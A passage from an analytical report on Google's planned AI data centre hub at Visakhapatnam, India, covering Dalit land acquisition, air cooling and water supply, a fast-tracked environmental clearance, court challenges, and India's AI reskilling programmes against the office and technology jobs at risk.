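The planned power supply totals about 2.1 GW, more than twice the 1 GW that Google announced. Part of the difference is for cooling. At a PUE of 1.4, 2.1 GW would run about 1.5 GW of servers, and the 0.5 GW of servers beyond Google's announced figure is probably room to grow. Filling all three campuses with AI servers would cost far more than the $15 billion Google has promised.

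Work may have started before the official ground-breaking on 28 April. BehanBox says satellite images show that clearing at Adavivaram began in February, months before the developer applied for environmental clearance there. Tuoi Tre News' *Google’s $15 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026) reports that earthmovers had stripped and terraced a hillside at Tarluvada when Reuters visited on 3 August. In October, AFP described excavators clearing forest and farmland. The state's target of 15 August 2028 leaves about 20 months from early December. That would be enough for an average phase of an Indian data center, but it is tight for a site this large where earthworks were still under way in October.

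### How the state got the land

Much of the dispute is about Tarluvada, a farming village outside the city. In the 1970s the state gave about two acres each to some landless Dalit families there. Dalits are the communities at the bottom of the caste system, whom other castes once treated as untouchable. A 1977 law bans the transfer of this "assigned" land, to stop richer people from buying it. The state is now taking the land back for the data center through its industrial land agency.

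Residents told Deccan Chronicle that the area included 111 acres of assigned land, 101 vacant acres, 88 acres that people were using without title and seven unclaimed acres. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a report that 200 acres belong to Dalit families. That figure may combine the assigned land and the land used without title, but people without title usually have the weakest claim to compensation.

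One farmer, Chandala Sadamma, received more than $82,000 for two acres of mango and cashew trees. She told AFP that the company took the land "without showing any respect", according to The New Indian Express' *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026). Another farmer, Relli Ramakrishna, used to walk to her farm every day but now stays at home. "There is nothing left for me to do," she said in Jacobin's *The Human Cost of Google’s AI Expansion* (2026). The same article shows a family building a house with its compensation.

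Some farmers welcomed the project. Bali Venkatraju, who gave up 11 acres, told Deccan Chronicle he expected more business for local shops and milk centers, and higher land values. Others refused to leave, and some said the compensation was below market value, according to The Business Standard's *Giant data centre over land belonging to Dalits sparking protests*.

It's hard to say what a fair price would be, because families couldn't legally sell assigned land on the open market. Sadamma got about ₹39 lakh ($41,000) an acre. Peri reported that in July the state allotted 91 acres elsewhere in the district for Google's logistics park at ₹55 lakh an acre, about 40 percent more. The plots may differ in quality, and the state also offered Tarluvada families subsidized land elsewhere. But the developers could easily have paid more. At Sadamma's price, all 600 acres would cost about $25 million,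 less than 0.2 percent of Google's investment.

The state says it is building new houses and handing them over to people who lived on the site. It denies forcing anyone to sell. Villagers told the Guardian that they had too little notice and that officials broke promises, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Says $15 Billion Visakhapatnam AI Data Centre Will Use Air Cooling* (2026). BehanBox reports that some Dalit families are still waiting for compensation.

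India's 2013 land acquisition law normally requires a study of the social effects and, for many projects, the consent of 70 to 80 percent of affected families. Andhra Pradesh amended the law to exempt projects in industrial corridors from both requirements. Researchers told BehanBox they knew of no social impact study for any planned or unfinished data center in India.

The 160-acre Adavivaram campus is on land that belonged to the Simhachalam temple. The government department that oversees temple property transferred the land to the industrial agency, which passed it to the Adani company within weeks. A petitioner in the state's High Court wants the land returned to the temple.

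### The choice of air cooling

According to government figures, Visakhapatnam needs 480 million liters of water a day but gets 410 million. The city often rations water. Activists have marched with banners reading "We cannot drink DATA". Smith says Google found in its own assessment that the local water supply was under pressure, so the company chose "advanced air cooling" from the start.

Data centers can get rid of heat by evaporating water, which saves electricity because evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the air. Each liter that evaporates carries away about 0.68 kWh of heat, so removing all the heat from 100 MW of servers this way would take about 3.5 million liters a day. Actual use is often lower because many sites evaporate water only in hot weather. BehanBox puts the water use of a 100 MW data center at up to 2 million liters a day.

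An air-cooled site uses fans to pass heat to the outside air, so it loses almost no water. Liquid can still carry heat away from the chips, as long as it circulates in closed pipes. But air cooling alone can't bring the liquid below the outdoor temperature, so on a hot day the site may need chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use a lot of power.

The table compares the two methods for 100 MW of servers. The water figures are based on BehanBox's upper limit and the clearances for Tarluvada and Rambilli, which allow 501,000 liters a day for 1,626 MW. The PUEs are rough assumptions for a hot climate.

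| | Evaporating water | Air cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Water per day | Up to 2 million liters | About 43,000 liters |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Total power | 120 MW | 140 MW |
| Electricity per year | 1,050 GWh | 1,230 GWh |

Air cooling would use about 175 GWh more electricity a year, which would cost $14 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The extra cost may be lower because evaporation works less well in Visakhapatnam's humid air, and because many liquid-cooled AI chips can run on fairly warm liquid, which reduces the need for chillers.

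Air cooling would save the city a large amount of water. Evaporative cooling for 1 GW of servers could use 20 million liters a day and make the city's water shortage almost 30 percent worse. With air cooling, the Tarluvada and Rambilli sites together would use about 0.1 percent of the city's supply. This small allowance is good evidence that Google will use air cooling as it says, because evaporative cooling would need far more water.

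Power plants may use some of the water that air cooling saves. Air cooling needs an extra 480,000 kWh a day for 100 MW of servers. An inland coal plant uses roughly 2.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, so generating this electricity could take 1.2 million liters, more than half of what the data center saved. Coal plants on the coast can use seawater instead.

Google could also have cooled the site by evaporating desalinated seawater. Desalination uses about 3.5 kWh per 1,000 liters, so 2 million liters a day would take 7,000 kWh, less than 2 percent of the extra electricity needed for air cooling. Google would have had to build a plant and pipelines and dispose of the brine, which could have caused a different environmental dispute.

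### Where the remaining water would come from

The clearances for Tarluvada and Rambilli list the state's rural water supply department as the water source. The Human Rights Forum is challenging this in court, arguing that the state didn't properly assess the effect on a rural drinking-water scheme. In August, the state told Reuters that it would not use any rural or residential water for the data centers. Either the state has changed the source since April, or one of its accounts is wrong.

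Google's pledge to replenish 120 percent of the fresh water it consumes will make little difference in Visakhapatnam. The target applies to Google's operations as a whole, by 2030, so the company could meet it with projects elsewhere. The two campuses would use 446,000 liters of fresh water a day. Even if Google replenished 120 percent of that locally, the area would have a net gain of 89,000 liters a day, and the city's daily shortage is almost 800 times larger.

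The other data centers planned around the city are a much bigger concern. Nara Lokesh, the state's IT minister, said 6.5 GW of them would need about 3 TMC (thousand million cubic feet) of water a year, according to Domain-b's *Andhra minister rejects concerns over Vizag data centres’ water use* (2026). That is about 85 billion liters a year, or 233 million liters a day, more than half of what the city now receives.

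Lokesh's figure also works out to about 3.6 million liters a day per 100 MW, almost exactly the amount needed to remove all the heat by evaporation. He may have given a safe upper limit. But if the figure is realistic, Google would be relying on evaporation for nearly all its cooling, which most of the other developers don't plan to do. He said the water would come from the share reserved for industry at Polavaram, a dam project on the Godavari River, so it wouldn't reduce the city's present supply. But the city could use that water too, and air cooling would leave most of it for homes and other industries.

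### Power, wildlife and jobs

Residents also worry about electricity. Google says it pays for grid upgrades, adds clean energy, and won't build where doing so would take power away from a community. The state plans six nuclear plants of 1.2 GW each, but they are unlikely to supply power before the mid-2030s.

EAS Sarma, a retired senior civil servant, objects that letting Google distribute its own power will cost the state's utilities revenue. This is fair, because Google's promise to pay for new equipment doesn't replace that revenue.

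The Tarluvada and Rambilli campuses would also have more than 350 backup diesel generators, which could supply about 970 MW, or roughly 60 percent of their combined planned power. If the generators run only in emergencies and short tests, they will add little pollution over a year, but testing large engines near homes is loud. Google says it will use sound-dampening measures.

Noise is also an issue for the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary, home to leopards and pangolins. The sanctuary is about 1.5 kilometers from the Tarluvada campus, according to the clearance, and 750 meters from the Adavivaram campus, according to a court appeal. The state says the project is farther away than the law requires.

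The Human Rights Forum argues that the project would bring few jobs for its size. Smith replied that each site supports hundreds of specialist jobs once it opens, plus nine jobs in the surrounding community for every job on site.

### Environmental clearance in nine days

India has no separate category of environmental clearance for data centers. Under rules from 2006, the central government reviews Category A projects, and state authorities review Category B. Projects in Category A or B1 need an environmental impact assessment and usually a public hearing, while Category B2 projects need neither.

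Andhra Pradesh put the Tarluvada and Rambilli sites in Category B2, treating them as ordinary building projects with less than 150,000 square meters of floor space. Each has about 149,000. The developer applied on 9 April, an expert committee discussed the plans the next day, and the state authority approved them on 18 April, nine days after the application. "You can't even get a death certificate in this time," VS Krishna of the Human Rights Forum told BehanBox.

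Floor space is a poor measure of a data center's effects. These buildings would use 1,626 MW across about 298,000 square meters, roughly 100 times as much power per square meter as an office. Two of India's largest planned electricity users avoided a full assessment because the rule, which was written for apartments and shopping malls, is based on floor space.

Sarma also argues that a Category B project within 10 kilometers of a protected wildlife area needs the central government's approval. If he is right, the state had no power to approve any campus this close to the sanctuary. The tribunal hearing the appeals will probably have to decide whether that condition covers building projects.

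The site's forest status is also disputed. The Tarluvada clearance says nearly 90 percent of the site falls within a reserve forest, but discounts this because a national survey map shows no forest there. The local forest officer had no objection. Sarma says a map alone can't settle whether land legally counts as forest.

Google says it commissions independent assessments of power, water, ecology and noise 12 to 24 months before a project begins, but it doesn't appear to have published those for Visakhapatnam. Publishing them would be an easy way to answer some of its critics, though it wouldn't replace an official assessment or a hearing where residents could challenge the findings.

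Researchers told BehanBox that states such as Andhra Pradesh approve data centers one at a time, without studying their combined effect on land, water and power. Even a good study of Google's site would miss this. By Lokesh's own figures, the data centers' combined effect on water is far larger than that of Google's site alone.

### The court cases and the moratorium

| Court | Who brought the case | Main claims | Latest known step |
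|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh High Court | Bolisetty Satyanarayana of the water group Jal Biradari | Misuse of temple land; strain on water; no impact studies | Still before the court in mid-September |
| National Green Tribunal, three cases | Human Rights Forum | No proper study of the effect on a rural water scheme | Pending in August |
| National Green Tribunal | Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councilor | Wrong category for Adavivaram; harm to a reservoir and the sanctuary | Hearing set for 26 October |

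The state's lawyer told the High Court that the state was taking "due care" to protect the environment and acting within the law (Pratap, 2026, *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment*). Verma (2026) reported on the case again on 14 September in *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam*. Satyanarayana also claims that the data centers won't process Indian data, but this argument is weak because Google plans to use them for Search, Maps and YouTube in India.

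Ganga Rao says the Adavivaram campus is just uphill from the Mudasarlova Reservoir, which supplies drinking water, and that digging could block seven streams that feed the reservoir (Thyagarajan, 2026, *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance*). The state has said the data centers won't take water from the reservoir, but that doesn't answer his complaint about the streams. An independent study of the slope could settle the matter, and he says nobody did one before the state approved the campus.

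No court appears to have stopped construction by early December. One still could, since an authority in Finland recently ordered Google to halt work on two sites there until it completes the required environmental assessments.

A statewide moratorium looks much less likely. The government told Reuters that the activists' claims were incorrect and misleading, but it called protest a democratic right and offered to fix any legitimate problems. Aruna reported that Chief Minister N. Chandrababu Naidu was still promoting new investment on 12 November, with 303 more agreements due to be signed at a business summit.

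In local elections on 4 and 5 November, two farmers who campaigned against a planned Reliance data center won ward seats in Bhogapuram, according to *From US midterms to AP local body polls* (Meenakshi and Singaravel, 2026). They ran as independents because no party would take up the issue. Their wins won't change state policy, but they might make other villages less willing to give up land.

### Land and water in the rest of India

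A gigawatt of data centers needs roughly 250 to 500 acres.

| Project | Land | Planned capacity | Acres per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google hub, first plan | 480 acres | 1 GW | 480 |
| Google hub, three campuses | 601 acres | 2.1 GW, including cooling | 280 |
| TCS, Hyderabad | 264 acres | Up to 1 GW | 264 |
| Adani, Naraj | About 250 acres | 1 GW | 250 |

The 5 GW of Nvidia-based data centers that $200 billion could buy would take up 1,250 to 2,400 acres, at most about a quarter of the AI township planned at Bidadi. Running 1 GW of data centers day and night on solar power would take about 4.4 GW of panels. At roughly 4 acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 17,600 acres, at least 35 times as much land as the data centers themselves. But solar farms can be built on dry land far from cities, while data center developers have to compete for plots near cables, substations and people.

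Land for data centers is also disputed outside Andhra Pradesh. In Mekaguda, in Telangana, a communist party claims that farmers received ₹7.7 lakh for land worth more than ₹1 crore. In June 2024 the authorities in Mumbai demolished Jai Bhim Nagar, a mostly Dalit settlement. The property developer Hiranandani now plans a data center in the surrounding township, but the reports don't establish that the data center was the reason for the demolition.

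Several of India's main data center cities are short of water. Chennai's reservoirs almost ran dry in 2019, and Bengaluru had a severe shortage in 2024. At BehanBox's upper rate, the 487 MW of data centers in these two cities would use about 10 million liters a day, well under 1 percent of the cities' water supply. All of India's data centers would use about 30 million liters a day, less than half of Visakhapatnam's shortage. Water is therefore a local problem that becomes serious when several gigawatts of data centers with evaporative cooling depend on the same source.

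Developers can often avoid using water for cooling. Amazon says it uses none for this purpose at any of its Indian data centers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Its permit for a site in Thane, near Mumbai, allows only 10,000 liters a day, for drinking water and restrooms. In October, Ashish Mittal of Crisil Intelligence named sites and water as two of the industry's three main hurdles, but he also said newer technology was reducing the need for water and power, webindia123 reported.

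Mittal wants faster help from the states. This would benefit almost everyone for water and power lines, but faster decisions on land and permits can lead to legal challenges. A full environmental assessment and public hearing at Visakhapatnam might have taken most of a year. The state saved that time by clearing the project in nine days, but it also gave opponents some of their best legal arguments. If a court now orders a full assessment, the delay will cost much more because the developers will already have hired builders and ordered equipment.

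## The workforce reskilling plan and the jobs at stake

In his February interview, Vaishnaw said India was expanding AI teaching in universities, training programs and online courses to build a large workforce with AI skills. Roy connected this to worldwide concern that AI could disrupt office and technology jobs. About 10 million Indians worked in technology or customer service in 2023, while the AI data centers that $200 billion could buy would probably employ fewer than 15,000 permanent staff.

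### Many programs and one new target

India has no single reskilling plan with one budget and one count of trainees. The ministries for IT, education and skill development each run AI courses, and so do states and companies. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from the government think tank NITI Aayog, calls these efforts fragmented and proposes an "India AI Talent Mission" to put them under one body. The government doesn't appear to have created the mission.

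The February 2026 budget added 10,000 technology fellowships at the Indian Institutes of Technology, India's leading public engineering universities. The budget gave few details of how the new skills measures would work or when they would start, according to *Budget 2026 and AI* from India's World.

On 15 August 2026, Modi promised to train 10 million young people across India in AI skills within a year, according to Xinhua's *India's Modi announces nationwide AI-skilling program on 80th Independence Day* (2026). He doesn't appear to have published a budget or said how much training a person would need to be counted. In late November the state of Gujarat said it would train 500,000 young people within a year, along with about 450,000 state employees, according to Webindia123's *Gujarat government aims to train 5 lakh youth in AI skills* (2026). Gujarat has about 5 percent of India's population,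 so its target for young people is roughly its share of Modi's 10 million.

Whether Modi's target of 10 million is ambitious depends mostly on the length of the course. YUVA AI for All, a free government course that takes four and a half hours online, had 8.5 million sign-ups in its first eight months, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Empowering India's Skill Ecosystem* (2026). Another course like it could reach 10 million quickly and cheaply.

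Job training costs much more. India's main scheme for short job courses is the Prime Minister's Skill Development Scheme, known by its Hindi initials, PMKVY. Free Press Journal puts the allocation for the latest version, PMKVY 4.0, at about ₹6,000 crore, and the scheme had trained 2.8 million people by June 2026. If the government spent the full allocation on them, training each person cost about ₹21,000 ($225). Training 10 million people at that price would cost more than $2 billion.

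In *Can India's Skill Ecosystem Deliver an AI Skilling Target of 10 Million?*, the policy specialist Kantha (2026) thinks the skilling target could be hard to meet unless the government relies on more online courses. Only about 5 percent of Indians aged 15 to 29 have had formal vocational training. About 70 percent of schools have computers, but a third have no internet access.

### What the main programs teach

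The table shows the main AI programs and their latest known numbers, which date from February to August 2026. The programs range from an introduction that takes an afternoon or less to support for a doctorate.

| Program | Who it teaches | Length | Enrolled | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YUVA AI for All | Anyone | 4.5 hours | 8.5 million | 2.65 million |
| SWAYAM | University-level learners | Varies; over 110 AI courses | 4.1 million | Not given |
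| FutureSkills Prime | Students and workers | Varies; over 2,800 courses, not all on AI | 2.3 million | 1.3 million |
| SOAR | Pupils from class 6 up, and teachers | 15 hours per pupil module, 45 for teachers | 230,000 | 29,800 |
| AI Careers for Women | Women at rural colleges | 320 hours | Over 10,000 | Not given |
| Data courses in IndiaAI labs | Beginners, mostly in smaller cities | Not given | 5,544 | 1,249 |
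| IndiaAI fellowships | Undergraduates to PhD students | Part of a degree | 686 | Not given |

The fellowships and labs belong to FutureSkills, a part of the IndiaAI Mission, which also funds the shared GPUs. FutureSkills has a budget of ₹883 crore (about $93 million) over five years, according to Sachdeva, who reviewed the program for the Indian think tank IMPRI. That is 8.5 percent of the mission's budget and less than a fifth of its allocation for computing. If the entire FutureSkills budget went to the 1.5 million technology workers whose jobs NITI Aayog considers at risk, each would get about $62 of training.

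The fellowships are far behind schedule. The government had awarded 686 of a planned 13,500 by August 2026, almost halfway through the mission's five years, according to Kashmir Life's *786 Jammu Kashmir Candidates Trained in AI, 416 Certified Under FutureSkills PRIME*. The PhD fellowships are closest to their target, with 228 of 500 awarded in Sachdeva's count. Undergraduates had received 288 of 8,000 and postgraduates 145 of 5,000.

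Sachdeva blames the shortfall on a rule that limits the fellowships to the 50 top-ranked institutions. The rule is probably only part of the reason, since 178 institutions now take part. The shortfall matters because India produces fewer than 500 PhDs in AI a year, and 44 percent of its top AI researchers work abroad, according to NITI Aayog.

The mission also plans 570 labs where people in smaller cities can practice with data and AI tools. Sachdeva writes that the mission has exceeded its target for labs, but she compares 31 labs with an early goal of 27. In August the government counted 27 labs at its own electronics training institutes. It had chosen vocational institutes and polytechnics to host the other 543 but hadn't yet set those labs up.

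The 27 labs have trained 6,051 people, or about 224 each. If all 570 labs trained that many each, they would reach about 128,000 people, only 1.3 percent of Modi's target. IMPRI's *IndiaAI Data Labs Network* puts the cost of each existing lab at ₹69 lakh ($73,000) over three years. At that price, the full network would use nearly half of the FutureSkills budget.

The lab courses cover data annotation (labeling images or text so an AI model can learn from them) and data curation (selecting and cleaning data). These are realistic first jobs for someone without a degree. But developers increasingly use AI models to label data, so basic annotation may not be a secure career.

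FutureSkills Prime, an online platform that the IT ministry runs with Nasscom, covers AI, cybersecurity and other new technologies. The government gave it ₹137 crore ($14.5 million) for 2026–27, up from ₹56 crore two years earlier, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Records 6,339 Enrolments Under FutureSkills PRIME, 3,630 Certified*. Of its participants, 86 percent come from smaller cities and 41 percent are women.

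SOAR (Skilling for AI Readiness) teaches schoolchildren, so it doesn't help programmers who might lose their jobs in the next few years. Apprenticeships would be more useful to young adults because they combine training with paid work. Employers took on about 1.2 million apprentices in the year to March 2026 under the main national scheme. But by December 2025 the scheme had trained only 1,480 in AI jobs, according to Free Press Journal's *India Trains 1,480 AI Apprentices Under NAPS-2 As Part Of SOAR Initiative*.

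### How many people finish

Enrolment is a weak measure because signing up for a free online course takes a minute and requires no commitment. Only 31 percent of the people who enrolled in YUVA AI for All had finished by August. Some of the others will have joined recently, but the course takes only four and a half hours.

The completion rate for SOAR was 13 percent. Officials said this was normal for free online courses, which 5 to 15 percent of learners typically finish, according to Telecom Live's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt’s AI courses certified*. They are right about online courses in general, but such low completion rates are a good reason not to count enrolments as training. The explanation is also weaker for the data courses in the IndiaAI labs, which offer hands-on teaching but where only 23 percent of registrants earned a certificate.

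FutureSkills Prime has a higher completion rate. About 57 percent of people who enrolled in a course finished one, and those who finished make up 38 percent of the 3.4 million people registered on the platform.

The totals also overlap. YUVA AI for All is available through FutureSkills Prime and iGOT Karmayogi, a training platform for government officials, so the same person can be counted more than once. More than 6.1 million officials have completed at least one AI course on iGOT Karmayogi. That may improve public services, but Vaishnaw was worried about other workers' jobs.

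India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined FutureSkills Prime for the years 2018–19 to 2022–23. Enrolment in the programme's free courses reached 687 percent of the target, but enrolment in the longer paid courses reached only 12 percent, according to ThePrint's *4.8 lakh Indians trained, only 85,000 placed* (2026). The auditors noted that companies didn't treat the Nasscom certificates as a mark of merit, which gave people little reason to pay for them.

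Many people drop out of PMKVY even though the government pays for the classroom training. By February 2025, 3.15 million people had enrolled in the scheme's latest version and 1.49 million had earned a certificate, according to parliament's Standing Committee on Labour, Textiles and Skill Development. Many completed the course but couldn't take the final assessment because they had missed too many classes. The dropout rate was 26 percent in IT courses, compared with 19 percent across the whole scheme, according to Business Today (2026).

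The scheme also slowed sharply just before Modi announced his target. The government wanted to certify 3 million people in 2025–26 but managed about 305,000, Careers360 reports. To reach 10 million in a year with similar courses, it would have to certify more than 30 times as many people.

### Whether trainees find work

None of the main AI programs appears to have published how many of its students found jobs. The best evidence comes from older programs, especially those covered in the auditor's report of April 2026. The auditors reviewed the records of two electronics training schemes, run by Vaishnaw's ministry, that had taught 488,000 people. About 340,000 earned certificates, and roughly 85,000 of these found work through the schemes, which is a quarter of those certified and 17 percent of everyone trained.

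Since 2015, the ministry's guidelines had called for a "place and train" model, in which training partners line up jobs before the course begins, but the ministry didn't apply it until July 2022. The auditors found 43 courses in which none of the 6,256 students got a job.

The true employment rate may be somewhat higher than 25 percent, because the schemes tracked people for only three months after certification. Government rules required a year, so the schemes would have missed anyone who took longer to find work. The auditors also found 446 cases in which the same person seemed to have registered under different identities and earned more than one certificate. In one case, a training partner certified someone in Uttar Pradesh twice for the same solar installation course within 13 days. The ministry replied that such errors affected a tiny share of records.

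PMKVY is much larger, and its placement rate depends on whom the government counts.

| Group | People | Found work | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified after short courses, 2015–16 to 2021–22 | 5.7 million | 2.4 million | 43% |
| Everyone certified under the first three versions | 11.1 million | 2.4 million | 22% |
| Everyone trained, on the dashboard in September 2026 | 2.85 million | About 200,000 | 7% |

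The government uses the 43 percent rate, according to Kashmir Life's *Over 1.22 Lakh Candidates Trained Under PMKVY in Jammu Kashmir*. The 22 percent rate, from Mukherjee's *Only 22% of candidates trained under PMKVY secured employment, shows data*, is the same number of jobs divided by a larger group, which includes people certified in skills they already had. Many of them were probably already working and didn't need a placement, so 43 percent is the fairer figure.

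The 7 percent rate that made headlines in September is too low to be a fair measure of PMKVY 4.0. The government stopped tracking placements for this version. Jayant Chaudhary, the junior minister for skills, told parliament that the government wanted trainees to be free to choose different career paths, according to IANS's *Over 1.11 Crore Certified Under PMKVY, Minister Highlights* (2026). Officials now follow trainees for a year by phone and online, and also count self-employment and further study as good outcomes.

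Counting self-employment is reasonable, since many Indians work for themselves, but dropping the old measure makes it impossible to tell whether the new courses work better than the old ones. This includes the AI courses, which PMKVY 4.0 introduced. By June 2026, about 544,000 people had trained for what the government calls "new-age" jobs, a category that covers AI, drones, semiconductors and electric vehicles.

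The government has also had PMKVY 4.0 evaluated independently in 12 states, according to Careers360's *Skill India Mission’s JSS scheme needs higher budget, infrastructure boost*. An evaluation can show the effect of training only if it compares trainees with similar people who didn't take the course. If 43 out of 100 trainees find work, but 35 out of 100 similar people do so without training, the course helped eight people find work, not 43. The placement figures from the auditors and from PMKVY don't include such a comparison or data on pay.

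### Training from technology companies

Technology companies have set training targets as large as the government's. In December 2025 Microsoft promised to train 20 million Indians in AI by 2030, twice its previous goal, and said it had trained 5.6 million that year. Amazon's cloud business is supporting a program to train 160,000 young people in cloud computing and AI, according to Webindia123's *NSDC, Cultus Education partner with AWS to train 1.6 lakh youth* (2026). Amazon's partners are Cultus Education and the National Skill Development Corporation, which also runs much of the government's training.

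Completion is also low in company programs. Future Ready Talent, a virtual internship program run with Microsoft, enrolled 1.86 million undergraduates, but NITI Aayog reports that few finished. Company and government totals can also count the same people, because Microsoft helps deliver the government's SOAR program.

These companies also benefit from the training, because a programmer who learns on Amazon's cloud is more likely to recommend it to an employer. This gives them a reason to teach people to use their products rather than the mathematics or research skills that India also lacks. Still, experience with a widely used product may help more in a job search than a general certificate.

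Google's newest program is smaller and closer to its data centers. On 1 December, the company said it would support training in solar power and battery operations through local colleges in Andhra Pradesh, The New Indian Express reported. The courses should help prepare people for the clean energy projects Google plans around Visakhapatnam. Google doesn't appear to have said how many people it will train.

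### Jobs in the data centers

Google expects hundreds of specialist jobs at each of its sites. If the three campuses at Visakhapatnam each had 300 to 900 permanent staff, the 1 GW hub would employ 900 to 2,700 people. An investment of $200 billion could buy 5 GW of Nvidia-based data centers. With the same staffing per gigawatt, they would employ 4,500 to 13,500 people, which works out to at least $15 million of investment per job.

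If the $200 billion went only into sites without servers, it could pay for about 30 GW, which would employ 27,000 to 81,000 people at the same rate. Even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of India's technology and customer service workers.

Google claims nine community jobs for each one on site, which would make the total for 5 GW between 45,000 and 135,000. Such estimates usually include guards, cleaners, and workers at suppliers and at the shops where employees spend their wages. Google has an interest in a high number, and some of these people would have had other work anyway.

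Construction needs many more people, but most of those jobs last only a few years, until the buildings open. A gigawatt site might need roughly 5,000 workers at its busiest, so even building all 5 GW at once would take about 25,000.

Data centers mainly need electricians, cooling technicians, network engineers and security staff, and a short course on chatbots won't prepare anyone for these jobs. India trains many of its technicians at Industrial Training Institutes, vocational schools that had 1.47 million students in 2025–26. Kantha cites a survey in which only 46 percent of the schools' students were considered employable.

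A government program called PM-SETU aims to upgrade 1,000 of these schools with help from industry and to train 2 million young people over five years. Andhra Pradesh was the first state to start, with a group of schools in Visakhapatnam. Those schools are probably the most useful part of the national training effort for people living near Google's site, especially if the data center operators help design the courses and promise interviews.

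Jobs running data centers also look safer from AI than many office jobs, because people still have to replace failed pumps and broken cables. NITI Aayog expects AI to raise productivity in managing computer infrastructure and networks by less than 10 percent, at least for now.

### The office and technology jobs at risk

Nasscom put the Indian technology industry's revenue at about $283 billion and its workforce at 5.8 million in the year to March 2025. NITI Aayog uses a broader count that includes technology staff in banks, factories and other businesses. Its report, written with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG, gives two scenarios for 2031.

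| Jobs | 2023 | 2031, if India does little | 2031, if India adapts well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |
| **Total** | **9.5–10.5 million** | **7.8 million** | **13.1 million** |

India would lose 1.7 to 2.7 million jobs in the bad scenario and gain 2.6 to 3.6 million in the good one. The "up to 4 million" new opportunities promised in a foreword to the report are more than its figures support. Four million is the gap between the two technology scenarios, so the foreword's figure may be the gain from the bad scenario instead of from 2023.

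The technology estimate depends mainly on two annual growth rates. NITI Aayog expects the IT services industry to grow by 3 to 9 percent and the price it charges per full-time worker to rise by 5 to 8 percent. Employment is roughly revenue divided by the price per worker, so jobs increase only if revenue grows faster than that price.

If the industry starts with 7.75 million technology workers and revenue grows 3 percent a year, it would have 5.3 to 6.6 million jobs after eight years, depending on the price per worker. With 9 percent growth, it would have 8.3 to 10.5 million. The report's figures of 6 million and 10 million fall within these ranges. But if AI let companies earn 12 percent more per worker each year, even 9 percent revenue growth would leave 6.2 million jobs.

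This is a risk because the report's productivity evidence is already old. BCG looked at more than 35 pilot projects and estimated that AI made software development 10 to 20 percent more productive overall, and up to 50 to 60 percent for simple programs. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, so the good scenario requires customers to buy a lot more software as it becomes cheaper to make. That has happened before, but it may not happen fast enough.

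Junior workers are the most exposed to automation. The report gives the example of a tester in Pune who designs and runs routine software checks, nearly all of which AI can do. AI can also do nearly all the work of a first-level support worker in Chennai who resets accounts and sorts requests. Senior people in both fields also deal with unusual problems and upset customers, which is harder to automate. But if companies stop hiring beginners, fewer people will gain the experience needed for senior jobs.

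AI could also bring some work to India. Software can now translate speech or soften an accent during a call, which makes it easier to serve American or European customers from Indian call centers. NITI Aayog says large customer service companies are already moving jobs to India for this reason. These companies are also using chatbots to answer simple questions, so the gain may not last.

Layoffs so far are a poor guide to how many jobs AI puts at risk. In July 2025 TCS said it would cut roughly 12,000 jobs, about 2 percent of its workforce. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills rather than AI. NITI Aayog cites a tracker that attributed almost 78,000 technology job losses to AI by mid-2025. That figure is not specific to India, and it is hard to know how many of those jobs companies would have cut without AI.

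Slower hiring could matter more than layoffs, because companies can shrink by not replacing people who leave. The largest Indian IT companies are preparing to work differently, since four of them have signed up for Copilot in bulk.

There is also a shortage of people with advanced AI skills. NITI Aayog cites a Nasscom forecast that demand for AI specialists would rise from at most 850,000 in 2024 to 1.25 million in 2026, while supply was only half of demand and growing more slowly. Kantha puts the number of AI professionals at about 600,000, which would leave a gap of about 650,000. Filling the whole gap could offset about a quarter to two fifths of the 1.7 to 2.7 million jobs lost in the bad scenario. But few call center workers could become AI engineers, and four and a half hours of training would not be enough for those who could.

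### Whether local computing creates jobs in using AI

Since data centers employ so few people, the reskilling effort depends on jobs that use AI in other businesses. Vaishnaw told the Associated Press, "India will become a major provider of AI services in the near future." It is unclear how much having the servers in India helps with that.

The case for local computing is strongest in research and regulated industries. NITI Aayog argues that cheap access to computing would help keep AI researchers from moving abroad, and a researcher who stays can start a company that employs others. Banks and hospitals that must keep data in India need local servers before they can use AI on it. They also need people to connect the AI to their existing systems, check its answers and train staff. Indian IT companies already do this kind of work, and some could sell it together with computing from their own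 data centers.

By August, the IndiaAI Mission's subsidized computing had also led to 62 AI prototypes and 20 systems in use, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Each could create work for the people who install and maintain it. But the government reports projects and GPU hours but not jobs, so nobody can tell how many people these systems employ or replace.

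Most of the computing subsidy went to a few developers of AI models. The Takshashila Institution calculated in *India AI Mission* (February 2026) that over 85 percent of the ₹1,100 crore (about $116 million) spent supported Indian generative AI models, leaving less than ₹165 crore for other users, such as startups that apply AI to farming or health. A model in many Indian languages could eventually help thousands of businesses, but its developer needs only a small team.

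Most office work can tolerate a short delay, so the location of the server makes little difference. The price may not fall either, because global companies don't have to pass on savings from cheaper Indian electricity. The idle GPUs in the government's scheme suggest that a shortage of computing power isn't the main obstacle.

Many of the new data centers will also serve customers in other countries, which the tax exemption encourages. For example, an American company could rent servers in Visakhapatnam to answer questions from users in Europe. Indian businesses that use local computing may use it to replace workers. Cheaper chatbots make it easier for a business to hire AI engineers to improve them, but also to operate without a call center.

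On balance, the case against a strong link between local data centers and jobs is more convincing. Local computing should bring India some research and installation jobs, especially in finance and health care, but the total number of jobs depends much more on foreign demand for Indian services and on workers' skills. Better and longer training would help India's technology workers even if Google, Reliance and Adani built no data centers.

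Tax from the data centers could help pay for that training. A fully equipped, foreign-owned 1 GW site would generate roughly $240 million a year in tax, and less than five months of that would cover the entire five-year FutureSkills budget. But the government doesn't appear to have set aside any data center tax for training.
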